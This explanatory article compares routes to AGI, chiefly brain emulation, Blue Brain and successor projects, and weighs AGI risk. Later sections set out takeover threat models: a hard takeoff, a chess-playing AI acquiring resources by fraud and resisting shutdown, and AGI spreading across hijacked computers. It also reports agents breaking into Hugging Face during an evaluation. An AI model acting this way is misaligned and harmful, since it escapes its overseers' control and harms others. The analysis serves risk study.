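# The risks of brain simulation and other AGI projects that lack safety measures

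## What kinds of AGI project are being compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have tried to build it in very different ways. Some engineer software that performs well by whatever means, and some study the brain and reuse its principles. Others build detailed computer models of brain tissue, as the Swiss Blue Brain Project did with rodent cortex. They usually do this to advance neuroscience, though a few hope the same techniques will one day copy a whole human mind into software. Since the 1990s, people have argued over how dangerous each kind of project would be if it succeeded before anyone had worked on its safety, and over whether funders and governments should restrain or support brain modelling.

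AGI contrasts with narrow AI, which is built to perform one kind of task. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) classed every AI system at the time as narrow and gave Atari games, board games and driving as typical domains. It described the boundary as a matter of degree, since driving is a more general task than chess and a single program had just mastered several board games. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, now handle too many kinds of task to be called narrow, but people disagree about how far they are from AGI. The online series *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* sets a demanding standard, under which an AGI should be able to found and run a company, as people can, without a more intelligent being assigning it tasks. The series describes the language models of its day as falling far short of that.

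### Three routes

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three main routes to AGI, which it calls de novo AGI, neuromorphic AGI and whole brain emulation. The first two can be called, more plainly, engineered AI and brain-inspired AGI. A small skill, such as recognising a face, can show how the routes differ.

Engineered AI includes today's language models and systems such as face recognisers. To build a face recogniser, an engineer can take an artificial neural network, a web of simple numerical units with adjustable connections, and show it many labelled photographs. After each wrong answer, a training procedure adjusts the connections to make the right name slightly more likely next time. The units are named after neurons, but the engineer keeps whatever works, without checking whether the finished network matches the brain's anatomy.

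A team on the brain-inspired route might study the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes take in, to find out how it gets from patches of light to a familiar face. The team would work out what each stage of processing picks out and how the connections change with experience, then write a program that uses the same method. The program would be based on how the visual cortex works in general, not on a copy of any one person's. Eth points out that where neuroscience leaves a gap, the builders can fill it with an algorithm of their own that does the same job in another way, so the program may follow the brain only in part.

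Emulation copies a particular brain. Suppose technicians record the neurons in a woman's visual cortex, the connections between them and whatever else affects their firing, then rebuild all of it in software. If the copy is good, it responds to faces she knows as her own cortex would, and makes the same mistakes. This copy is a partial brain emulation, a loose category that covers any model, method or finding that captures some of what makes brains intelligent without reproducing a whole person. Whole brain emulation copies enough of the brain that the software behaves as the woman would. People also call such a copy an upload or an em.

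The last two routes draw on the same science, but Eth argues that brain-inspired AGI takes more conceptual understanding, while emulation takes more knowledge of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) go further in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They write that, in principle, an emulator needs only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Its builders might produce a working copy without being able to explain how it recognises anyone. In practice, they would need some understanding of function, if only to know which data matter and how to test the result.

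### Simulating tissue and emulating a person

Everyday usage treats "simulation" and "emulation" as near synonyms. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them: a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to those results, at some suitable level of description. They put this in mathematical form as well. A system has an internal state *x*. A rule *f* updates the state at each step in the light of the input *I*, and another rule *g* turns the state into an output *O*:

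x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G* simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it receives the same inputs and starts from nearly the same state. It emulates the system only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. In the face example, *f* is how the woman's neurons affect one another from one instant to the next. A trained network that correctly names everyone she knows matches *O* using an *F* quite different from *f*, so at best it simulates her.

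Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which two almost identical starting states drift apart, so no model could track the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then behave in a way that the original might have.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction and give an example that was not available in 2008. A language model trained on someone's diary will convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would either recall the event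 or find that it had no memory of it.

Neuroscientists who simulate brains usually have a more modest aim than making either kind of copy. A researcher who wants to know why a patch of visual cortex falls into a certain rhythm might wire together model neurons of typical shapes in typical proportions and see whether the rhythm appears. This model is not engineered AI, because nobody has trained it to do a task. It is not brain-inspired AGI either, because nobody has drawn a general method out of it and put that method to work. Nor does it copy an individual, since a person's knowledge of particular faces presumably depends on how strong her particular connections are, and a model built from averages loses that information. Sandberg and Bostrom do not count even a simulation of an entire animal, complete with body and surroundings, as a true emulation if it is based on data about the species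 rather than one individual.

Such work can be placed on their scale of success, which starts with inventories and scans and rises to a model that shows activity typical of a brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation, with the full range of human behaviour and learning but nobody's memories, ranks higher, and the emulation of an individual ranks higher still. Much scientific simulation aims at brain-like activity or something smaller, while an AGI would appear only at the species-generic level. Eth puts such a generic human brain somewhere between brain-inspired AGI and whole brain emulation. A model does not move up the scale just by being larger. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations on large computer clusters that approach the size of the human brain, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons.

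A simulation can still help other people towards AGI. Anyone who wants to emulate a brain needs good neuron models, software that runs billions of them, and ways to check a model against living tissue, and simulation projects develop all of these. They help brain-inspired AGI less directly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that it would be useful to AI if researchers could run the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently as a general learning system. An engineer could then use the learning rule without simulating the rest of the biology. Spillover here means effects like this, where the results of one project change how soon and how safely others reach AGI.

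### The three steps of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work of emulating a brain into scanning it, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

In the version they think most likely, scanning destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one, probably with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres can be about 50 nanometres across or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the workshop's consensus was that the images would have to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed at the level of single connections comes from the visual cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it measures one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Human proofreaders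 have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

Translation turns the images into numbers. Software corrects distortions, fills in lost slices and follows each fibre from one image to the next. It then has to find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals), sort the cells into types and estimate how each part behaves. The first result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. A connectome is not enough to make a working model, because an image of a synapse shows where it is but much less about how strongly it acts. A connectome of the woman's visual cortex would show how its neurons connect, but it couldn't tell her cousins apart as a working copy could. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure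 an unsolved problem.

Running the model takes memory, processing power, fast links between processors, and simulated sensory input. For example, a photograph has to reach the emulated cortex as the signals an eye would have sent, so somebody must model the eye and, for a whole brain, the rest of the body and its surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom think a bare-bones emulation could do without most of the simulated body and surroundings for a short while, but they add that people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

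The difficulty of each step depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows yet. The roadmap assumes that below some scale the details stop mattering, much as someone copying a computer program can ignore the currents in the chip. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed this cut-off between a model of spiking neurons and one that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two suggested that a first emulation might have to go down to the level of protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no such cut-off.

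The 2025 report still lists how much detail emulation needs as an open question. It also divides the work differently, into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and emulating the brain with a body. Recording is separate because a map of dead tissue leaves much about the living circuit undetermined. Eth raised this objection to the roadmap in 2017, arguing that emulation would probably need nanoscale probes inside living brains. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

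### Friendly AI

Much of the early argument about these routes used the term "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length work from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), describes the design features that would make an artificial mind benevolent. A short companion article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity, and gives the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of "unFriendly" AI. The capital letter marks a technical term, so a system with a pleasant manner but harmful goals would not qualify as Friendly.

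*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists several other terms for this kind of work, including "AI safety engineering" and "motivation selection", and uses "safe AI". "Safety measures" is broader than any of these. It covers all work meant to keep a capable system's goals and actions acceptable to people, including testing, containment and oversight as well as the design of the goals.

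Advocates of Friendly AI thought people needed to design a machine's goals. They rejected the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that some goals are pointless or cruel. Their main reason, later named the orthogonality thesis, was that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea back to Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. On this view, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, whatever those goals are. For example, more training makes a face recogniser better at finding a face in a crowd, but doesn't enable it to tell whether the person is a lost child or a dissident in hiding. If a machine's goals conflict with people's, more intelligence makes matters worse, because the more capable side usually gets its way. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014),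 in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, add that control could pass from people to machines quite suddenly.

Barrett and Baum cite opponents of the thesis who expect very intelligent minds to become altruistic and cooperative, partly on the game-theoretic ground that agents who deal with one another often do better by cooperating. That may hold among rough equals, but it is less reassuring about a machine so far ahead of people that it gains little from their cooperation. The thesis is also weaker than some uses of it suggest, because it is only a claim that a brilliant machine with bad goals is possible. How likely a particular project is to build one depends on where the machine's goals come from. Engineers have to put goals into a designed machine somehow, while an emulated person would already have a human being's values, for better or worse.

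### Two questions in one debate

Participants in the early debate, much of it in essays and forum threads, often conflated two questions. The first is how dangerous a given project would be if it succeeded with no safety measures. The second is whether it would be better for emulation to arrive before other AGI.

Someone can believe that emulation is the safest kind of AGI and still oppose all work on it. The post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this position. It accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a programme that solved anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would mostly give useful ideas to AI developers. Eth wants emulation to come first, provided that work on it does not raise the chance of brain-inspired AGI arriving before it. Both view a finished emulation favourably but disagree about what the research would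 produce along the way, which a study of how an emulated person would behave cannot settle.

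## What have Blue Brain and later brain simulation projects achieved?

Large brain simulation projects have run for about twenty years, long enough to check what they produce along the way. The best known, Blue Brain, began in June 2005, when the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a technical university in Switzerland, agreed with IBM to install a Blue Gene supercomputer on its campus. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded and directed the project. According to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*, his team built its first model of a cortical column, a small vertical block of cortex, in the summer of 2006 using simplified neurons. The team announced an initial model of a rat's column in November 2007.

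### What Markram promised and what Blue Brain built

Markram's public expectations changed a lot between 2006 and 2009. In May 2006 he told an audience in Boston that the project would probably outlive everyone there, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. IBM wrote in a case study of the partnership that EPFL planned to have a biologically accurate, functional model of the human brain by 2015. In July 2009 Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an article in *The Atlantic*, noted ten years later that this hadn't happened.

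In November 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced that his team had simulated a cat brain, and the work won a major computing prize. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reports that Markram called it a "hoax" and a "scam" in an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer. Outsiders had no good way to judge the dispute, because researchers had no agreed test of whether a model does what the animal's brain does. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems.

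Blue Brain's central scientific result was a digital reconstruction of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in the area that handles sensation from the hind leg. The reconstruction, described in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015), contained about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

Nobody had mapped those synapses in a real rat. The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue, stained them, and traced the full shapes of 1,009 into the computer. It sorted the cells into 55 types by shape, or 207 by shape and electrical behaviour. Software then made many slightly varied copies of the traced cells and packed them into a virtual block, following estimates of how many of each type belong in each layer. Where the branches of two cells overlapped, the software could place synapses between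 them, within limits the team took from real tissue.

The researchers stimulated this block and compared its activity with experiments they hadn't used to build it. It reproduced a range of findings from tissue slices and living animals without anyone tuning its parameters to fit. It also showed a sharp transition between a state in which the neurons fire together and one in which they fire more independently. This was an achievement because it suggests that general rules can fill in much of what nobody has measured. But the block had no leg attached and no task to perform, so these comparisons tested only whether its activity resembled real brain activity, not whether it could do anything a rat does.

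Later models were much larger. In 2019 Blue Brain generated a statistical version of the wiring of a mouse's whole neocortex, with 10 million neurons and 88 billion synaptic connections. In 2023 it released a model of rat sensory cortex with over 4 million detailed neurons, about 130 times as many as in 2015. The project closed at the end of 2024. Its final website declared its mission complete, saying it had developed the main algorithms for building "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain". But Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* states that the copies capture average information about mouse neurons and are not exact twins of any specific brain, so they are not emulations of a mouse. In 2015 the team planned to put a mouse brain model in a simulated body, but its final achievements do not include a virtual mouse that behaves like a mouse.

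Blue Brain left other researchers about 300 papers and 18 million lines of code, and an independent foundation now offers them its tools. In 2022, the team and its collaborators modelled how synapses strengthen and weaken in the cortex, a result that an AGI developer might have wanted most. With a single set of parameters, the model matched the behaviour of several kinds of pyramidal cell, the cortex's main type of excitatory neuron. This suggests that the cortex may use a common learning rule. Even if it does, knowing when a synapse gets stronger doesn't explain how billions of such changes produce useful learning.

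### The Human Brain Project

In 2010 the Blue Brain team assembled a consortium to apply for European funding. A key objective was to reconstruct and simulate the whole human brain. The consortium won the funding in January 2013, and the Human Brain Project began that October. Theil (2015), in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, put the award at $1.3 billion and found the project in disarray after two years. More than 800 people signed a July 2014 open letter attacking its science and organisation. By the time of IEEE Spectrum's *The Human Brain Project Reboots*, the project had shifted focus from simulation to informatics, which in practice meant brain atlases, databases and shared software.

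The Human Brain Project ended in 2023. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) reviewed it for the European Commission in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*. They count €607 million of EU funding, more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions and over 3,000 publications. Their highlights include a detailed atlas of the human brain, a simulation engine that doctors are testing in an epilepsy trial, and EBRAINS, an online platform that gives neuroscientists data and computing tools. The highlights do not include a simulated human brain. The review is very favourable, and readers may want to discount it a little because the Commission also funded the project.

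Scientists closer to the work disagreed about how far it had got. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* quotes the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac as saying, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Viktor Jirsa, who sat on the project's board, said that researchers now had all the tools to build a real digital twin of a brain, a much weaker claim than the one Markram made in 2009.

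The project also produced results other than brain simulation. Pipa and colleagues credit it with progress in neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware with circuits that work somewhat like neurons, and praise its work on brain-inspired AI and robotics. The project opened two neuromorphic machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, to outside users. It therefore spent part of its effort on technology for AI, which matters for the claim that partial results are dangerous. None of this is AGI, or evidence that the project brought AGI much closer.

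### Why a worm with 302 neurons is still unsolved

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, and biologists have had a nearly complete connectome, or wiring map, for it since 1986. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that a wiring map is not enough.

If one of the worm's neurons, A, has a synapse onto another, B, the image leaves the strength of that synapse uncertain, as in any connectome. It also doesn't show whether a signal from A makes B more or less active (the sign of the connection), or how fast the effect builds up and fades (its dynamics). To work out the sign, a researcher would want to know which chemical A releases and which receptors B has, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures very little of either. Ten connections of unknown sign allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different circuits with the same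 wiring diagram. The worm has thousands of connections, and their strengths can take any value in a range, so the diagram rules out far fewer circuits than it seems to.

Researchers also have to measure the neurons themselves, because each one stores charge and reacts to input in its own way, and these properties change as the animal learns. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside synapses, and a connectome doesn't record these. For decades, researchers usually measured a neuron's electrical properties by attaching an electrode to it by hand, and with effort one researcher could do this for about three neurons at once.

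Modellers who lack these numbers can guess them, then adjust the guesses until the model behaves properly. A team at Hiroshima University did this in 2004, using machine learning to find values that made a virtual worm respond to a poke on the head as a real one would. But many sets of values can produce the same response. If the team found the wrong set, the virtual worm will respond incorrectly to other stimuli.

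A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher building his own worm simulation, describes how two such projects began. On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili announced a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm. Within about a year he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, had gathered a team for what became OpenWorm, an open-source project that some people in the AGI debate considered dangerous. At MIT, David Dalrymple started a rival project called Nemaload. He planned to use light to switch neurons on and off in living worms, thousands of times, and see how the rest of the nervous system responded. In 2011 he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still unsolved in 2020.

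The problem was still open in 2025. Dalrymple's forecast isn't quite a test of his method, because he abandoned Nemaload in 2012. OpenWorm continued, but according to *Asterisk*, a lack of data kept it from making much progress over the next decade towards a scientific simulation of the whole nervous system.

Zanichelli and colleagues sound more positive, and report that worm models with simulated bodies now reproduce basic behaviours. The two accounts are compatible, because a model fitted to crawling can crawl convincingly without matching a real worm in other ways. The *Asterisk* article calls for a simulated worm that reacts to disturbances as a real one would and keeps doing so without its errors accumulating. No model has passed that test, but the article says it is now possible. Faster microscopes and fluorescent proteins that light up when a neuron is active let researchers watch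 much of the nervous system at work. The article proposes recording thousands of worms, so that software could infer the missing numbers. This is plausible, but the plans of 2011 were plausible too, and they have not produced a model that passes the test.

### The state of the field in 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues require a "minimal brain emulation" to have a complete connectome with verified synapses, many cell types, and connections that grow and disappear with experience. It must also divide each neuron into compartments instead of treating it as a single point, and include the interacting chemical systems that alter how whole circuits behave. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, and how closely it matches the living animal is measured separately. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of several species on ten dimensions, none did well on all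 of them.

Modellers most lack data on structure and activity from the same animal. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. Many of these recordings take only 1 to 30 snapshots a second, too slow to catch individual spikes, and last minutes or hours. Passive recording also isn't enough, because researchers need to disturb particular neurons and see what changes. Bigger brains are harder to record because current optical methods reach only about three-quarters of a millimetre into tissue.

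The proposed solution is to learn in small animals how structure predicts function, then apply what was learned to maps of larger brains. This would avoid the need to record every neuron in a human brain, but if the rules differ between fish and people, even a perfect human connectome might go unused. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes some progress, a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and structure from one larval zebrafish.

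Brain mapping has gone better. On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain of Google announced the publication of a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, made over a decade with the Janelia Research Campus in the United States. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest complete brain map so far by number of neurons. Human experts checked the map. Because it includes the nerve cord, researchers can trace paths from the senses to the muscles. They can also compare it with maps of female flies to begin to see how much individual flies differ.

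Philip Shiu, who later worked on the emulation report with Zanichelli, built a model from an earlier map of a female fly's brain. When he activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted that the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube would fire. Shiu has said that the model is extremely simplified, and it does not reproduce a whole fly's behaviour.

The largest dense map of mammalian brain tissue is still the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. Researchers have also imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

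The cost of mapping a brain's neurons and their connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain of roughly 100 million neurons would cost $10 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish's, which raises the real cost, while better AI for tracing them lowers it. Mapping a mouse brain looks like a very expensive scientific project, but the cost would have to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands before anyone paid to map a human one.

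### How much computing would it take?

The computing power needed to simulate a human brain depends on how much detail matters. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that it would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second to simulate the brain as a network of spiking neurons, 10²² with detailed electrical models of each cell, and 10²⁵ if the simulation also tracked the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Following single molecules would take 10⁴³, which no foreseeable computer could supply. Most participants in the roadmap's workshop favoured a level of detail somewhere from spiking to chemical models, a range that spans a factor of ten million in computing power.

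Zanichelli and colleagues give newer estimates for simple models of a mouse brain: 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron. The whole brain then needs about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which one modern AI chip can manage. It also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven of the largest chips they consider, at 288 gigabytes each.

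Multiplying the same figures by 86 billion gives a rough human estimate of 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and enough memory to fill about 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips. This probably understates the need, since human neurons may have more connections to store. Moving signals between thousands of chips is also a serious problem. Still, if simple neurons were enough, a rich organisation could already buy the hardware, but it would not know what numbers to put into it. Computing speed has advanced further than any other part of the problem, so fast computers don't mean that emulation is close. If emulation required chemical detail, computing could become the obstacle again.

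### Flourish and the search for a core algorithm

The company Flourish is betting that none of this detail is necessary. In June 2026 it announced raising $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), drawing on a report in *Wired*, says that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money and that Alphabet's investment arm GV also invested. Chowdhry, in *Flourish*, names the founders as Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur. They want to find the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build AI that needs far less energy, computing power and training data than current systems. The company claims that a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy to process information as a human brain.

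Flourish is working towards brain-inspired AI, not emulation, so it could stop studying the brain as soon as it found a method that worked. It may not find one, because the brain may have no single core algorithm, and a learning rule that works in living tissue may do badly on a chip. The size of the investment in Flourish doesn't show that either worry is wrong, but it is some evidence about incentives. In one round Flourish raised almost as much as the EU spent on the Human Brain Project in ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

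### Could emulation still come first?

The growth of brain maps gives a crude estimate of when the first human connectome will arrive. The worm's map had 302 neurons in 1986, a verified map of half a fly's brain had 25,000 in 2020, and the map of the male fly's nervous system has 166,000 in 2026. The record doubled about every 4.4 years over the whole period, but about every 2.2 years since 2020. A human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system, so a human map is about 19 doublings away. At the faster pace, it would arrive around 2068. If the pace sped up again to one doubling a year, it would arrive around 2045.

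Three data points give the calculation only weak support, and a large programme with new microscopes might achieve several doublings at once. But the calculation covers only the map, which a team would still have to turn into a working model. Nobody has done that for the worm, forty years after its connectome appeared. Januszewski and Jain write that modelling the human brain remains out of reach.

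So whole brain emulation looks very unlikely to arrive before other AGI, unless engineered and brain-inspired AI both stall or governments hold them back for decades. Better AI is the most obvious thing that could speed up emulation, since it already does most of the tracing in connectomics and might learn to predict function from structure. But an AI that could take over most of the remaining scientific work would probably be close to AGI, in which case emulation would still come second.

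## What makes an AGI project without safety measures dangerous?

Blue Brain ran for almost twenty years without coming near AGI, so the simulation itself presumably posed a tiny danger. But projects also affect one another, which makes it harder to compare Blue Brain with a small company that sets out to build AGI directly. A rough comparison needs three estimates: the chance *p* that a project reaches a dangerous level of capability, the chance *c* that a catastrophe follows if it does, and the spillover *s*, the change the project causes in the risk from everyone else's projects.

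risk = p × c + s

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a project that aims at AGI without safety measures has a 1% chance of success over the next twenty years, and success would lead to catastrophe half the time. Its direct risk is 1% × 50%, or 0.5%. If a brain simulation project has a 0.01% chance of producing something dangerous, and that would also lead to catastrophe half the time, its direct risk is 0.005%, a hundredth as much.

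Suppose the simulation project's publications raise the chance that somebody else builds AGI by half a percentage point, from 20% to 20.5%. If those projects are just as careless, this adds 0.5% × 50%, or 0.25 percentage points, to the risk. About 98% of the total risk of 0.255% then comes from the publications' effect on other projects.

| Invented case | Direct risk | Spillover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
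| AGI project, ignoring spillover | 0.5% | – | 0.5% |
| Brain simulation | 0.005% | 0.25% | 0.255% |
| Brain simulation, ten times likelier to succeed | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| Brain simulation, twice the spillover | 0.005% | 0.5% | 0.505% |

Making the simulation ten times more likely to succeed barely changes its total risk, while doubling its spillover raises that total above the AGI project's. If the real numbers are similar, the debate over whether a simulated brain might become dangerous concerns about 2% of the risk.

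The comparison still overstates the simulation's relative risk, because AGI projects publish too. If the AGI project had the same half-point effect on others, its total would be 0.75%. The simulation is riskier only if it raises other people's chance of success by about one percentage point more than the AGI project does.

Spillover can also make other projects safer. Suppose the same publications reduce the chance of catastrophe after somebody else's success from 50% to 49%. The risk from other projects then rises from 10% (20% × 50%) to 10.045% (20.5% × 49%). That is an increase of 0.045 percentage points, compared with 0.25 without the safety gain, so a small gain in safety cancels most of the harm of helping others succeed. If other projects were going to succeed anyway, the publications mostly make them succeed sooner, and the harm depends on how much safety work people would have done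 in the lost time.

### The case that AGI is dangerous by default

Most of the early argument was about *c*. Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute thought it was very high for any advanced AGI that lacked a design for Friendliness. Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, called this view the "Scary Idea" in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He wrote the essay after commenters on his blog told him that creating an AGI without a proof of its Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. The Singularity Institute had helped fund OpenCog's start in 2008, and Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the institute.

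Goertzel had never seen the argument that such projects are dangerous laid out clearly, so he put it together himself. A randomly chosen possible mind would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon change into one that didn't respect them. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", repeatedly improving its own design and becoming far more intelligent too quickly for anyone to stop it. Unless its builders started from a provably Friendly design, the result would probably be a superhuman machine that didn't respect people's right to exist.

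An AGI could be dangerous even if nobody gives it a hostile goal. Barrett and Baum cite an example from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which an AI whose only goal is to play chess well hoards the world's resources to play better. An ordinary chess program has much the same goal but is harmless because it can reason only about chess. A general system could work out that more computers would improve its game, that it could get them by fraud, and that its owners might try to switch it off.

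Sceptics in forum debates replied that machines do nothing without an incentive, and that builders would have to add a drive to expand as deliberately as they add restraint. The chess example partly answers this objection, because the machine seeks resources only as a means to its goal. But the argument applies best to a machine that plans far ahead and can always gain from more resources. A machine that answers a question and then stops has much less reason to take over anything.

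### Goertzel's reply and his plan for OpenCog

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong view on how likely a takeoff was to end well if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was. He mainly objected that the institute's supporters had shown that a disaster was possible and then talked as if it were likely.

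His point about values is the weaker one. People's values changed a great deal while people held them, which is little evidence of how far a machine's version could drift. His point about gradual progress matters more, because slower change would give researchers time to notice and fix problems.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a mathematical model of a computer may not hold for a real one, because scientists may still revise the physical laws that govern it. Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a goal precise enough for a proof. He also suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. If he is right, no project has a proof of safety, so lacking one doesn't distinguish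 reckless projects from careful ones.

He proposed that researchers build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot butlers and scientists' helpers, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. Once these experiments had produced a solid theory, humanity would decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or make an "AGI Nanny" to watch for dangerous technology. OpenCog was his own attempt at a practical AGI design. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about a hard takeoff, and he thought people would die if humanity gave up on AGI, because AGI could help cure diseases.

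The two sides therefore disagreed about whether an early-stage AGI would stay weak long enough for anyone to study it. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff thinks the artificial toddler might be the system that takes off. Researchers have studied fairly general language models for years without a hard takeoff, which supports Goertzel's view but doesn't show that the rest of his plan would work. The plan ends with humanity making a joint decision, and a company that has spent heavily on AGI has a strong reason to go ahead whatever the experiments show.

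### Are narrow systems safer?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, rejected an assumption that Yudkowsky and Goertzel shared, arguing in 2011 that general intelligence might not exist and that specialised machines would easily beat it in the marketplace if it did. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and computers had taken over human skills one at a time, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each skill improved very fast for a while, but intelligence in general did not. Szabo also thought that machine learning could go only as far as accurate simulations allowed. A program could learn to design electronic circuits because engineers can simulate circuits well, but most of the world is much harder to simulate.

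If Szabo were right, *p* would be close to zero for every AGI project, and safety work could concentrate on particular machines and their uses. His forecast has been only partly correct. Specialised chess engines still beat language models at chess, but companies now sell single systems that write, translate and program. These systems avoided much of the simulation problem by learning from text that people had already written. A general system can also use specialised software, as an accountant uses a spreadsheet, so it doesn't need to outperform that software.

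An AI system does not have to be general to be dangerous. Barrett and Baum include a "self-improvement specialist" among the possible starting points for a catastrophe. This AI would at first be worse than people at most things but good at programming and AI research, and it could use those skills to give itself others.

People also sometimes call a system narrow when they mean its current task is narrow. Such a system can still act outside that task if its abilities and its computer's connections allow it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

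### Could an AGI spread from a supercomputer?

Some forum sceptics objected that an AGI that needed a supercomputer like Blue Brain's couldn't copy itself onto thousands of hijacked home computers. A brain simulation needs processors that exchange data with very little delay, they argued, and the internet is too slow for that. Only a few copies could run, and people could cut off their power or their connections.

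Blue Brain's first supercomputer had a peak speed of a little over 2 × 10¹³ calculations a second. A single modern AI chip is faster than that, so computers this fast are no longer rare.

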